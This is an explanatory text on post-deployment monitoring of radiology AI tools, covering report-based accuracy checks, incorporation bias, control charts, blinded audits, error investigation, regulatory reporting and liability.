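A department can estimate the AI's accuracy by comparing its output with radiologists' reports. People would take too long to read thousands of reports, but a language model can do so.

Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, applied this to 332,809 head CT scans from 37 American practices. Aidoc's tool had flagged 13,569 of them for bleeding. In a sample of 200 that radiologists reviewed, the language model was almost always right about whether the report described a bleed. The odds of a false flag were about seven times higher on scans from Philips machines, and nearly four times higher on scans with artefacts. The sample is too small for precise figures, but an average for the whole network would have hidden the problem with Philips scanners.

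Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, found the task harder. They gave nine language models the impressions from 29,766 head CT reports at 14 hospitals and used the answers to score another bleed detector. Two radiologists read 1,726 of the impressions, mostly from cases where the detector and the language models disagreed, and could not tell from 236 (14%) whether the patient had a bleed. Some contained little more than "no change". The language models also tended to count scalp bruises as bleeding inside the skull, because the instructions had not ruled them out.

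The detector's apparent accuracy depended on which language models read the reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.52 when GPT-4o alone read them and 0.57 when all nine models voted. If a hospital changed its language model mid-year, its chart could show an improvement in a detector that had not changed. The hospital could guard against this by rerunning a fixed set of old reports whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

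### Why signed reports stop being independent

Flanders and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem, known as incorporation bias. The radiologists could see the detector's output when they wrote the reports that the researchers used to judge the detector's accuracy. The more radiologists rely on a tool, the more accurate it seems by this standard.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a brain bleed, and a tool flags 40 of them along with 30 patients who don't have one. Its true sensitivity is 80%, and 57% of its flags are correct. The table compares how well the tool would appear to perform when checked against reports by careful readers and by over-reliant ones, assuming both groups accept all 40 correct flags.

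| | Careful readers | Over-reliant readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds they find among the 10 the tool missed | 9 | 5 |
| False flags they accept, out of 30 | 3 | 15 |
| Tool's apparent sensitivity | 43 of 52 (83%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Flags that appear correct | 43 of 70 (61%) | 55 of 70 (79%) |

The tool is the same in both columns. The over-reliant readers miss four more bleeds and report 12 more that don't exist, yet the monitoring figures improve. The problem is worse with drafted reports because the signed text may be the AI's own wording, so comparing the draft with the signed report partly compares the AI with itself.

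The ideal standard, according to the Royal College of Radiologists in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), is the pathology result or the patient's final outcome, though the college accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as alternatives. Pathology is independent of the AI, but patients whose scans look normal rarely have a biopsy, so it provides little information about what the tool misses. Reports written during silent running are also independent, but they become outdated as scanners and patients change. For current cases, a department needs some second readings by radiologists who have seen neither the AI output nor the first report.

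When a tool reports normal X-rays by itself, a department has neither overrides nor radiologists' reports to monitor. Nash and colleagues warn against relying on incident reports instead, because staff report so few problems with medical devices.

### Agreement among several models

Another way to check a tool without relying on signed reports is to run other models on the same images. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to detect brain bleeds and compared their results with those of a commercial tool on 2,919 head CT scans.

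| | Commercial tool right | Commercial tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The tool was wrong in 35% of cases where at least one model disagreed, and in 9% of cases where all five agreed. A disagreement is a useful prompt to look again, although the tool was usually right even then. The 138 errors that all the models shared mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled blood, which are also the cases where a radiologist would most need a warning.

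Fang and colleagues suggest tracking the level of agreement each week, so that a sudden drop would point to drift, but they haven't yet tested this. It would miss the problem if a new scanner caused the same errors in all the models. The approach also takes a lot of work to set up, since the benefit of more training data levelled off only after about 10,000 labelled scans, and each new task needs its own set of models.

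### A control chart for one tool

A control chart helps a department decide whether a change in one of these signals is more than chance. It plots the signal each week against limits calculated from a period when the department believed nothing was wrong. Cook and colleagues set the limits for their counts from earlier years' data.

Take an invented chest X-ray tool that raises 200 flags a week, of which radiologists usually override 16%, or 32. Even if nothing changes, the number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

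√(200 × 0.16 × 0.84) ≈ 5.2

The department could set its lower alarm limit two standard deviations below 32, so that 21 or fewer overrides would trigger an alarm. It could also use three standard deviations, a common choice in manufacturing, which would lower the threshold to 16.

| True override rate | Chance of an alarm each week, limit of 21 | Chance of an alarm each week, limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
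| 16% (no change) | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 12% | 30% | 5% |
| 8% | 92% | 57% |

With the limit at 21, the department gets about one false alarm a year and would notice a fall to 12% after about three weeks on average. With the limit at 16, it would get a false alarm once in 30 years but need about five months to notice the same fall. A false alarm takes somebody an afternoon of reviewing cases, so 21 is the better choice here. The department could also use an upper limit of 43 to detect falling accuracy, which would add slightly more than one false alarm a year. If the number of flags changes much from week to week, the department has to recalculate the limits each time.

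Many tools produce too few flags for this to work weekly. The eight sites in the lung-clot study together had only about 35 flags a week. An alarm set two standard deviations below the expected number of overrides would go off only at one override or none, and would have about a 7% chance of detecting a fall in the override rate from 16% to 12% in any given week. Monthly totals would work better. Charts for individual radiologists have even fewer flags each, and together they produce more false alarms. If 40 radiologists each had a chart with a 1.8% weekly false-alarm rate, the department would investigate someone because of a false alarm in about half of all weeks.

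A small, lasting change is best detected with a running total, like the one Luis and colleagues used. If the true override rate of the chest X-ray tool falls from 16% to 14%, each week has about four fewer overrides than expected, which is well within normal variation. After 12 weeks, the total is 48 below the expected number, while chance alone would usually move it by about 18 in either direction.

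An alarm is useful only if somebody has to respond to it. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to name one person to be responsible for monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. Suppose this is Dr Rao, a consultant radiologist, and the chart shows 19 overrides on Monday morning. Dr Rao first checks whether the software version, the scanners, the patients or the staff on duty changed that week. If none of these explains the fall in overrides, a colleague who hasn't seen the AI output re-reads 50 of the X-rays on which radiologists accepted a flag. If more of those flags are false than in the baseline period, Dr Rao shows the cases to the radiologists who accepted them and decides whether to change the display or switch the tool off. If Dr Rao hasn't acknowledged the alarm by Tuesday evening, it goes to a named deputy.

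## Auditing signed reports

When Dr Rao's colleague re-reads 50 X-rays without seeing the AI output, the department gets an independent judgement of whether each signed report was right, which it cannot get from its logs. An audit routinely collects such judgements on a sample of reports, whether or not an alarm has gone off.

Signed reports are sometimes wrong when the AI tool is right. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a study of head CT scans taken after an injury, experts disagreed with the signed report on three scans. Radiologists had missed one brain bleed and reported two that weren't there, and the AI was right all three times. A hospital that used signed reports as its standard would have counted all three as AI errors.

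### Peer review and the RADPEER scale

The most widely used form of audit in North America is RADPEER, a peer review programme run by the American College of Radiology (ACR). A radiologist who reports a new scan also scores the report on the patient's earlier scan of the same area, if there is one.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report |
| 2 | The report missed or misjudged something, but understandably |
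| 3 | The report missed or misjudged something that radiologists should get right most of the time |

The reviewer can add "a" to a 2 or 3 if the discrepancy is unlikely to matter clinically, and "b" if it is likely to. Missing a tiny cyst might score 2a, and missing a large pneumothorax 3b.

Checking an earlier report while reading a patient's newer scan takes little extra work, because the reviewer already has the patient's images open, and the newer scan may show what a doubtful shadow turned into. But this kind of audit misses patients who never have a second scan, and busy reviewers skip cases. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013), software chose the cases at random for ten radiologists in Edmonton, Canada. The radiologists still left 24% of the 2,241 assigned cases unreviewed, and one radiologist skipped 74% of their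 own assigned cases.

The reviewers found discrepancies in only 0.7% of reports, compared with 2.9% to 4.4% in earlier RADPEER studies. The programme did not include CT or MRI, which may explain part of the gap. O'Keeffe and colleagues also suspect that reviewers gave a score of 1 to reports they had minor disagreements with.

Reviewers often disagree too. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 radiologists scored the same cases, and their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11. Other review methods give much higher discrepancy rates. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* reports 14% between trainees' provisional CT reports and the consultants' final ones, and *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* cites major discrepancies in 5.8% of cases and minor ones in 21.1%. A department therefore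 learns little by comparing its rate with a published one, including the 2.4% Aidoc reported for CT reports written with its drafts. It can learn more by comparing its own reports from two periods, with the same reviewers following the same rules.

Many departments are replacing scores with peer learning, in which radiologists discuss errors and "great calls" as a group. Radiology Today quotes a radiologist who says that RADPEER took up everyone's time and "nobody saw results". Peer learning may well teach people more, but it can't show how often reports are wrong, because colleagues pick the cases for being instructive. A department that uses AI drafts also needs to check a random sample of reports.

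### Hiding the AI output from the auditor

A RADPEER reviewer sees the earlier report along with the images, so the report can anchor the reviewer just as AI output can. An auditor of AI-assisted reports should start with the images, the request and any earlier scans, and write down the findings before opening the signed report or the AI output.

A UK company whose radiologists report scans remotely used nearly this order in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*. Its 30 auditors looked at each head CT first and then at the original report and the AI's marked image, and none audited their own reports. The sample was not truly random, because the auditors picked cases from a shared list and could open only those from hospitals whose systems they had access to. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, two experts re-read a random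 sample of 3,409 head CTs but could see the original radiologists' conclusions. The researchers also excluded scans on which the experts could not agree. Those were probably the hardest, so excluding them would make both the tool and the radiologists look better.

The auditor shouldn't know which reports began as AI drafts either, since someone who distrusts AI may look harder for mistakes in them. The wording can reveal an AI draft, so software could reduce the signed report and the auditor's reading to plain lists of findings before anyone compares them. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts the findings from two reports, pairs them up and grades the differences. Radiologists checking its work confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted, but only 75 of the 100 it called clinically significant. Radiologists agree less about which errors are significant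 than about how many there are, so the program could match the findings and people could judge significance. Where the two readings differ, another radiologist should decide which is right without knowing which one the hospital sent out.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how an AI tool can seem more helpful than it is when the labels used to judge it come from the same source as those it learned from. In the study, 51 high-school students looked for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays from a public collection, with and without an AI tool trained on that collection's labels. Judged by those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the labels or the AI's answers, and classed 23 of the 50 as indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from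 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. Most of the apparent benefit came from the indeterminate images, for which the panel would not have called any answer right.

The students were not clinicians, and the panel's members often disagreed, so their grades cannot be treated as ground truth either. An audit form should let the auditor answer "uncertain", and the department should report those cases separately instead of counting them as right or wrong.

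### Follow-up scans, biopsies and outcomes

A biopsy, an operation or a later scan may settle some disagreements that looking at the same image again can't. O'Keeffe and colleagues call comparison with the patient's eventual outcome the definitive method, but say it would take too long and cost too much to apply to all of radiology. A department can still make this comparison for a few diagnoses. For example, each month it could list patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer and find their chest X-rays from the previous two years.

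A later diagnosis doesn't prove that the report was wrong. *Evaluation of the interval cancer rate and its determinants* traced 43 probable interval cancers in the breast screening programme of Girona, Spain, and could classify only 22. Twelve of those were true interval cancers, which had appeared since the screening, and only three were cancers that readers had missed.

Hindsight also affects the reviewer. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) cites estimates that readers had missed between 10% and 35% of such cancers, depending partly on whether the reviewer knew about the later diagnosis. The department should therefore mix the old X-rays of cancer patients with those of people who stayed well, and not tell the reviewer which are which.

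### Cases on which the tool and the radiologist agree

To save experts' time, some researchers review only cases where readings conflict. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI tools all called 3,517 of 3,902 head CTs negative, and only the other 385 went to adjudication. Adjudication revealed eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed, but it could not reveal any that all five readings had missed.

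Five matching readings are fairly reassuring, but most departments have only one radiologist and one tool, and the radiologist has often seen the tool's answer. RT Medical summarises a study of Aidoc's lung-clot tool on 29,500 scans, in which an expert panel reviewed the 2.2% of cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed and sided with the radiologist in 89% of them. The study reported a sensitivity of 99% for radiologists with AI, but the true figure may be lower because the panel would not have reviewed clots that both missed.

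The invented counts below show how much such a review can miss. They cover 10,000 head CTs, of which 500 show a bleed.

| Tool | Signed report | Scans | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | Bleed | 410 | 10 |
| Bleed | No bleed | 150 | 12 |
| No bleed | Bleed | 66 | 6 |
| No bleed | No bleed | 9,374 | 28 |

Reviewing all 216 disagreements between the radiologists and the AI uncovers 18 of the 56 wrong reports, including 12 of the 40 missed bleeds. The department would therefore conclude that its radiologists had detected 460 of 472 bleeds (97%), when they had detected 460 of 500 (92%). The 28 bleeds that both the radiologists and the AI missed are the largest group of errors, and automation bias would add to them.

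To find these, the department has to sample the scans that both called normal. It could review every disagreement, 100 of the scans that both called bleeds, and 300 of those that both called normal, then weight each group's results by its size. The estimate would be rough because each missed bleed found among the 300 would represent about 31 in the whole group, but reviewing only the disagreements would give no estimate.

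When AI drafts a report, a sentence that the radiologist left unchanged is the equivalent of an agreed case. An audit that looked only at edited drafts would miss reports that radiologists signed without reading.

### How many reports to audit

A small audit that finds no errors is weak evidence that errors are rare. If auditors find no errors in *n* randomly chosen reports, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*, so zero errors in 300 reports only rules out a rate above about 1%. In the example, a 1% error rate among the agreed normals would mean 94 missed bleeds. The actual number was 28, and a random sample of 300 agreed normals would include none of them about 40% of the time.

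Detecting a change takes more reports. To compare a discrepancy rate *p*₁ in one period with *p*₂ in another, the number needed in each period is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The last column of the table assumes a department produces 200 drafted reports a day and audits four of them (2%).

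| Rise in discrepancies | Reports needed in each period | Days in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% to 7.2% | 310 | 77 |
| 2.4% to 4.8% | 940 | 235 |
| 2.4% to 3.6% | 3,160 | 790 |

Even if the discrepancy rate doubled from 2.4% to 4.8%, the department would need 235 days of audits from before the change and another 235 days from after it to detect the increase. By then it would have signed 47,000 drafted reports since the change, and about 1,100 more of them would have a discrepancy than at the old rate. Auditing 10% of reports instead of 2% would shorten each period to 47 days. Either way, the department would audit 940 reports in each period, which would take about 78 hours at five minutes a report.

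A small routine audit is too slow to serve as an alarm. A better approach is to audit a modest random sample all year and audit heavily for a few weeks after a tool goes live or is updated, or when a control chart shows a change. Auditors should read reports from both periods in one shuffled batch. Otherwise, if they became stricter over the year, the reports would appear to have got worse.

### A fixed local test set

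In July 2026, Paola Clauser, who heads women's imaging at the Medical University of Vienna, proposed a quicker check on the tool itself, in which each institution would regularly evaluate its AI on a separate set of images representative of its own patients. She warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good tool might overlook a change after a software update. Her editorial, which Hall quotes, accompanied Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment.

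A small set of cases is more informative when the department runs the same cases through both versions. Suppose the old version finds 180 of 200 abnormalities and the new one finds 170. If the versions were tested on different sets of 200, a gap that size could easily be due to chance, but with the same set the department can count the abnormalities that only one version found. If the new version misses 12 that the old one found and finds two that the old one missed, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 times.

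Clauser was also concerned about updates to the mammography machine. A fixed set of images can't test the effect of an update, because the images were taken before it. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with weekly figures from one scanner. A software update in week 6 led to an alert in week 7. The site paused the AI, corrected the way it prepared the images and tested it again, and the figures were back to normal by week 10. After a scanner update, a department needs new images, and somebody has to establish the right diagnosis for each.

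In a second editorial on the same experiment, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess argue, according to AuntMinnie, that evaluation must move from algorithms alone to complete diagnostic systems. A tool can score as well as ever on the test set while its users grow careless. The department could ask radiologists to read part of the set with the tool, but they would know it was a test and might be more careful than usual.

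### Known-answer cases in the worklist

Evans and colleagues studied how radiologists read when they don't know which case is a test. Over nine months, they inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal screening work of a Boston hospital. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

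Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancer is in real screening, although the two settings differed in other ways. An auditor who relies on a formal test may therefore greatly underestimate how much people miss at work. Evans and colleagues suggest using the method for quality audits.

Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of real luggage and tells security officers immediately when they have found one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that under EU rules, officers at many airports who detect too few of these threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. At the airport they studied, officers found 88% of the inserted threats but rated 34% of the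 images as flawed or implausible, for example because a gun was lying on top of a small purse. Officers who learn to spot fakes may score well without being good at finding weapons. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting complete, real mammograms under invented names.

Inserted cases might also keep people alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared on only 10% of screens. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added screens that contained a T and gave feedback, and false alarms did not rise. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added screens contained it. If that holds in radiology, inserting cases with lung nodules would do little to help radiologists detect rib fractures.

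In the survey *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, 44% of the radiologists who responded opposed using fictional patients to monitor their performance and 31% supported it, although only 10% of those invited replied. The most common objections were the time taken from clinical work (89%) and confusion when a radiologist tries to phone in an urgent result for a patient who doesn't exist (84%). The software could prevent such calls by telling the radiologist that the case is a test as soon as they enter an abnormal finding, much as Evans and colleagues did.

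The small number of test cases is harder to fix. Each of the Boston radiologists saw only about eight in nine months, about half of them cancers. That is enough to assess a department but not a person. To test vigilance towards AI, the inserted cases should include abnormalities that the department's own tool has missed, shown with the tool's original output. None of these studies included such cases.

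### Pooled registries

A registry collects data from many hospitals, so it can reveal faults too rare for one hospital to notice. The ACR's Assess-AI registry covers at least 12 uses of imaging AI, including the detection of brain bleeds, lung clots and misplaced tubes, according to a 2026 ACR release. Hospitals send in the AI's results, details of the scan and patient, and the report text with identifying information removed. According to the ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model extracts the findings from each report, and a hospital can compare how often its AI and reports agree with the rates at similar sites and the national average.

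The main objection is incorporation bias, which pooling doesn't remove. If radiologists over-rely on the tool everywhere, the national average rises too, and a hospital with a serious problem looks normal. The ACR calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models make mistakes. The ICE Community reports that the ACR also gives hospitals a tool for investigating conflicting cases locally, but this too reviews only disagreements.

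The registry is still useful for comparisons. If one hospital's agreement rate falls after an update while rates stay level at hospitals on the old version, the update is a likely cause. These comparisons need many participating hospitals, and uptake was low when Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported four health systems fully live and dozens more joining. A registry could also pool blinded re-readings. If twenty hospitals each audited four reports a day from the same drafting tool, they would reach 940 in 12 days.

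### Who should do the audit

| Auditor | Advantage | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The radiology practice | Can correct a report the same day | Reviewers judge their colleagues, and the practice may earn more from faster reporting |
| The vendor | Sees errors from many sites | Wants to sell the tool |
| The hospital | Holds the pathology results and patient records | Chose the tool and may depend on the time it saves |
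| An outside body | Gains least from a favourable result | May rely on fees from the sites it audits |

One organisation can have several of these conflicts of interest. Radiology Partners supplies radiologists to hospitals, and its subsidiary makes a drafting tool. Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment* describes how the practice also monitors AI tools by comparing their output with radiologists' reports. A hospital that relied on the practice's figures would be trusting a company that benefits if both the tool and the radiologists look good, though the figures may still be correct.

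Outside bodies also have interests. The ACR is a professional body for radiologists, and it charges groups between $1,500 and $12,500 for Assess-AI, depending on their size. It also treats RADPEER results as privileged and prohibits their disclosure. Confidentiality may make reviewers more candid, but it prevents patients and the public from checking what the reviews found.

Splitting the work would limit how much any one party's interests could distort the audit. The hospital could draw the random sample and keep the list of which reports involved AI, while radiologists at another hospital do the readings. Two hospitals could do this for each other. Remote review is practical; *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* describes it across a network of municipal outpatient hospitals. The vendor should be told about every error attributed to its tool so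 that it can fix the cause, but should have no say in which reports the auditors read or whether the hospital publishes the results.

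## Investigating an error and assigning responsibility

An audit can show that a signed report was wrong, but not why. Suppose an auditor finds a pneumothorax on last Monday's X-ray, but the signed report, which began as an AI draft, says there isn't one. The department should first correct the report and ring the doctor treating the patient, who may need a chest drain that day. Somebody should also tell the patient what happened. An investigator then has to find out whether the model missed the pneumothorax, the software lost the finding on its way into the report, or the radiologist deleted a correct sentence. The answer determines what needs fixing and often affects who pays.

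### What the audit trail has to hold

The audit trail is the stored record of what the AI produced, what the clinician saw and what anyone changed.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Name, version and settings of the tool, including thresholds | Can the department reproduce the result? |
| Identifiers of the images the tool received | Did it analyse the right patient and the complete scan? |
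| The original output, with scores and error messages | What did the model find? |
| When the output arrived, and when it appeared on the clinician's screen | Could the clinician have used it? |
| The clinician's first impression, if the software recorded one | Did the output change a correct answer? |
| The draft and every edit, with the editor's name | Who added or removed the wrong statement? |
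| When the clinician opened the images and signed the report | Was there time to check? |
| Who opened the draft before sign-off | Did another doctor act on unverified text? |

Investigators need the software version because a product's name doesn't identify the software that analysed a particular X-ray. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology in which 44.9% had undergone version updates. Investigators also need to check the system clocks, because if the AI server's clock runs three minutes slow, a result that arrived after sign-off can appear in the log as one the radiologist saw and ignored.

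Some systems destroy this evidence in normal operation, including the Mainz reporting pipeline and the NHS monitoring platform described earlier. The EU's AI Act will require six months of logs, but even that may be too short, because a patient may not learn for two years that a report missed a lung nodule. A hospital should keep the records for at least as long as patients have to bring a claim, and suspend automatic deletion as soon as it learns of a serious error.

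### Telling a model error from a faulty connection or a poor check

Running the stored X-ray through the same version of the tool is usually the quickest test. If the tool now finds the pneumothorax, it may have received an incomplete or incorrect image on Monday. Some drafting models word the same case differently each time, so the investigator should repeat the run several times before drawing a conclusion.

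| What the records show | Where the error arose |
|---|---|
| The tool received the right image and misses the pneumothorax again | The model |
| The tool's output names the pneumothorax, but the draft doesn't | The connection |
| The draft names it, and the radiologist deleted it | The check |
| The draft omits it, and the radiologist signed | The model, and possibly the check |

The last row is the hardest to judge, because a radiologist can miss a subtle pneumothorax without being careless. The investigator could mix the X-ray with others and show it to five colleagues who don't know about the incident. If all five see the pneumothorax, the radiologist probably should have seen it too. Another five colleagues could read the X-ray with the original draft on the screen. If only two of them see the pneumothorax, the draft probably made the error harder to catch, and telling the radiologist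 to be more careful won't prevent the next one. Ten readings can't prove this, but they are better evidence than the opinion of one reviewer who already knows the outcome.

The first explanation for an error can be wrong. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had a negative result from HeartFlow, software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and doctors found the result had been a false negative. It looked like an error by the algorithm, but the company traced it to one of its human analysts.

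An investigator also has to separate a wrong output from its effect on the patient. Sebin and Sebin cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which a language model advised clinicians during consultations. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no serious adverse events related to the tool. An investigator would have needed to log both outputs and injuries to find the 67 bad recommendations without overestimating the tool's danger.

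### Suspending the tool and finding other patients

One miss is not usually a reason to switch a tool off. A tool with 90% sensitivity will miss three of every 30 pneumothoraces on average. The chance that it misses five or more of 30 is about one in six, but the chance that it misses eight or more is less than one in 100. A department that finds eight misses in 30 should suspend the tool while it investigates.

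Some faults justify suspending the AI tool after a single case because they can affect the next patient in the same way and the person checking may be unable to notice them. Examples are a result filed under the wrong patient's name, an analysis that fails without a warning, and a version that nobody in the department approved. Sebin and Sebin recommend setting these triggers before an incident and matching the response to the fault. If only one scanner's images cause trouble, the department can exclude that scanner. If an update caused the problem, the department can go back to the previous version, provided the vendor still supports it.

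The investigator then has to look for other patients with the same error. Suppose an update went live on 2 March, the department discovered a miss on 23 March, and the tool analysed 4,200 X-rays in between. Running them through the old version might give a different answer on 90. Radiologists should re-read those 90 first, beginning with patients who have gone home, because nobody is watching them for symptoms. They should then re-read a random sample of the other 4,110, since both versions may share a weakness. If a sample of 300 contains no further misses, the 4,110 could still contain as many as about 41 (roughly 1%), so the department has to decide whether that risk justifies re-reading them all.

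If the fault lay in the connection, a query can identify the affected cases exactly by listing every case in which the tool's stored output contained a finding that the draft lacked. This only works if the hospital kept the output.

### Reporting to the vendor and the regulator

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Individual doctors can report voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch program. As Babic and colleagues note, user error can be part of a reportable event, so a hospital shouldn't rule out a report just because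 a radiologist signed off on the AI's mistake.

In the EU, manufacturers report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days, and publish field safety notices when they correct a fault. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that manufacturers will have to use EUDAMED, a common European database, once its incident section is running. Duties on hospitals and doctors differ between countries. In recommendations cited in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, the European Society of Radiology says suppliers are legally responsible for monitoring their products but expects radiologists to report incidents and give structured feedback.

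A report containing only "AI missed pneumothorax" is of little use. Sebin and Sebin propose that it also include the tool's version, the state of the input, the output and its stated uncertainty, what the clinician did, what happened to the patient, and whether the problem has recurred. Where possible, it should give the number of scans the tool has analysed, since ten misses in 1,000 scans need a different response from ten in a million. Nobody has yet tested whether reports in this form prevent harm.

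### What the FDA's database shows about AI devices

The FDA stores these reports in a public database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues matched it to AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports: 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. Only two reports came under QAS, the FDA's product code for radiology triage and notification software. By comparison, the lung-clot tool described earlier disagreed with radiologists on about 1,800 scans at eight sites.

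Such tools make mistakes, but these seldom count as malfunctions. A triage tool with a stated sensitivity of 90% is working as described when it misses one clot in ten. Babic and colleagues describe a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That single case isn't an error, because the estimate allowed for a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. If the device gives the same estimate to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. But the fault is visible only across the group, and the reporting system collects cases one at a time.

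Many reports are also incomplete or misleading. All 943 omitted where the event happened. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 21.9% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 12.7%. Both deaths involved users of the glucose meter, but neither report gave evidence that the meter had contributed. In one case, the spouse who reported the death later made clear that the meter had nothing to do with it. The HeartFlow case is recorded as a device injury, although an analyst made the mistake.

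*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports about only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. A device with no reports may still be unsafe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. For 22 of the recalled devices, they found neither an FDA report nor a field safety notice in any of 18 European countries. They searched by manufacturer and product name, so they may have missed some, but a hospital that relied on these databases for early warning would apparently have had none for about half the recalled devices.

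Problems with how people use a device deserve particular attention. In Ren and colleagues' study, 31 devices had reports or notices about usage, and 12 of those devices were recalled. Their estimated risk of recall was about three times as high, although the data were compatible with anything from no increase to a tenfold increase. An older analysis of 266 reports, which Sebin and Sebin also cite, found that 16% described actual harm. Problems with use made up only 7% of the reports, but 56% of them involved harm, compared with 13% of problems with the device itself. More than two-thirds of the reports concerned a single mammography machine, so they are weak evidence about software that drafts reports or marks images.

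Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should report every three months on changes to a product's training data and to where hospitals use it. These updates would cover some of the gradual failures that individual reports miss. They wouldn't show how often radiologists sign wrong outputs, because the manufacturer doesn't normally see the final radiology report.

### Whom a patient can sue in the United States

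| Party | What it controls | Usual claim in the US | Usual claim in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician who signed | The reading and the edits | Negligence | Negligence, under national law |
| The hospital or radiology practice | Caseload, installation, testing and monitoring | Negligence, its own or an employee's | Negligence or breach of contract, under national law |
| The vendor | The model, its warnings and its updates | Product liability or negligence | Product liability, without proof of negligence |

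To win a malpractice claim, a patient must show that the radiologist owed a duty of care, failed to meet the standard of care, and caused an injury by doing so. In one mock trial, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the standard was the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists" in the circumstances. A wrong report therefore isn't automatically negligent. RADPEER similarly distinguishes understandable misses from those that radiologists should usually avoid.

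AI doesn't remove this duty. The law treats a decision-support tool as the radiologist's instrument, not as a colleague who shares the blame, according to the radiologist Jonathan Mezrich in a Health Imaging report. It is less clear how an ordinarily careful radiologist handles a draft. If most radiologists start editing drafts without first reading the whole image, a defendant could argue that this is ordinary practice. The patient's lawyer could reply that the product's instructions required an independent review of the complete study.

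The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. In guidance adopted in 2024, it holds physicians ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for resulting harm. It expects them to be able to explain why they followed or rejected a recommendation. It also warns that following the AI's advice without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. The guidance isn't law, but state boards can draw on it in disciplinary cases, and a patient's lawyer can quote it.

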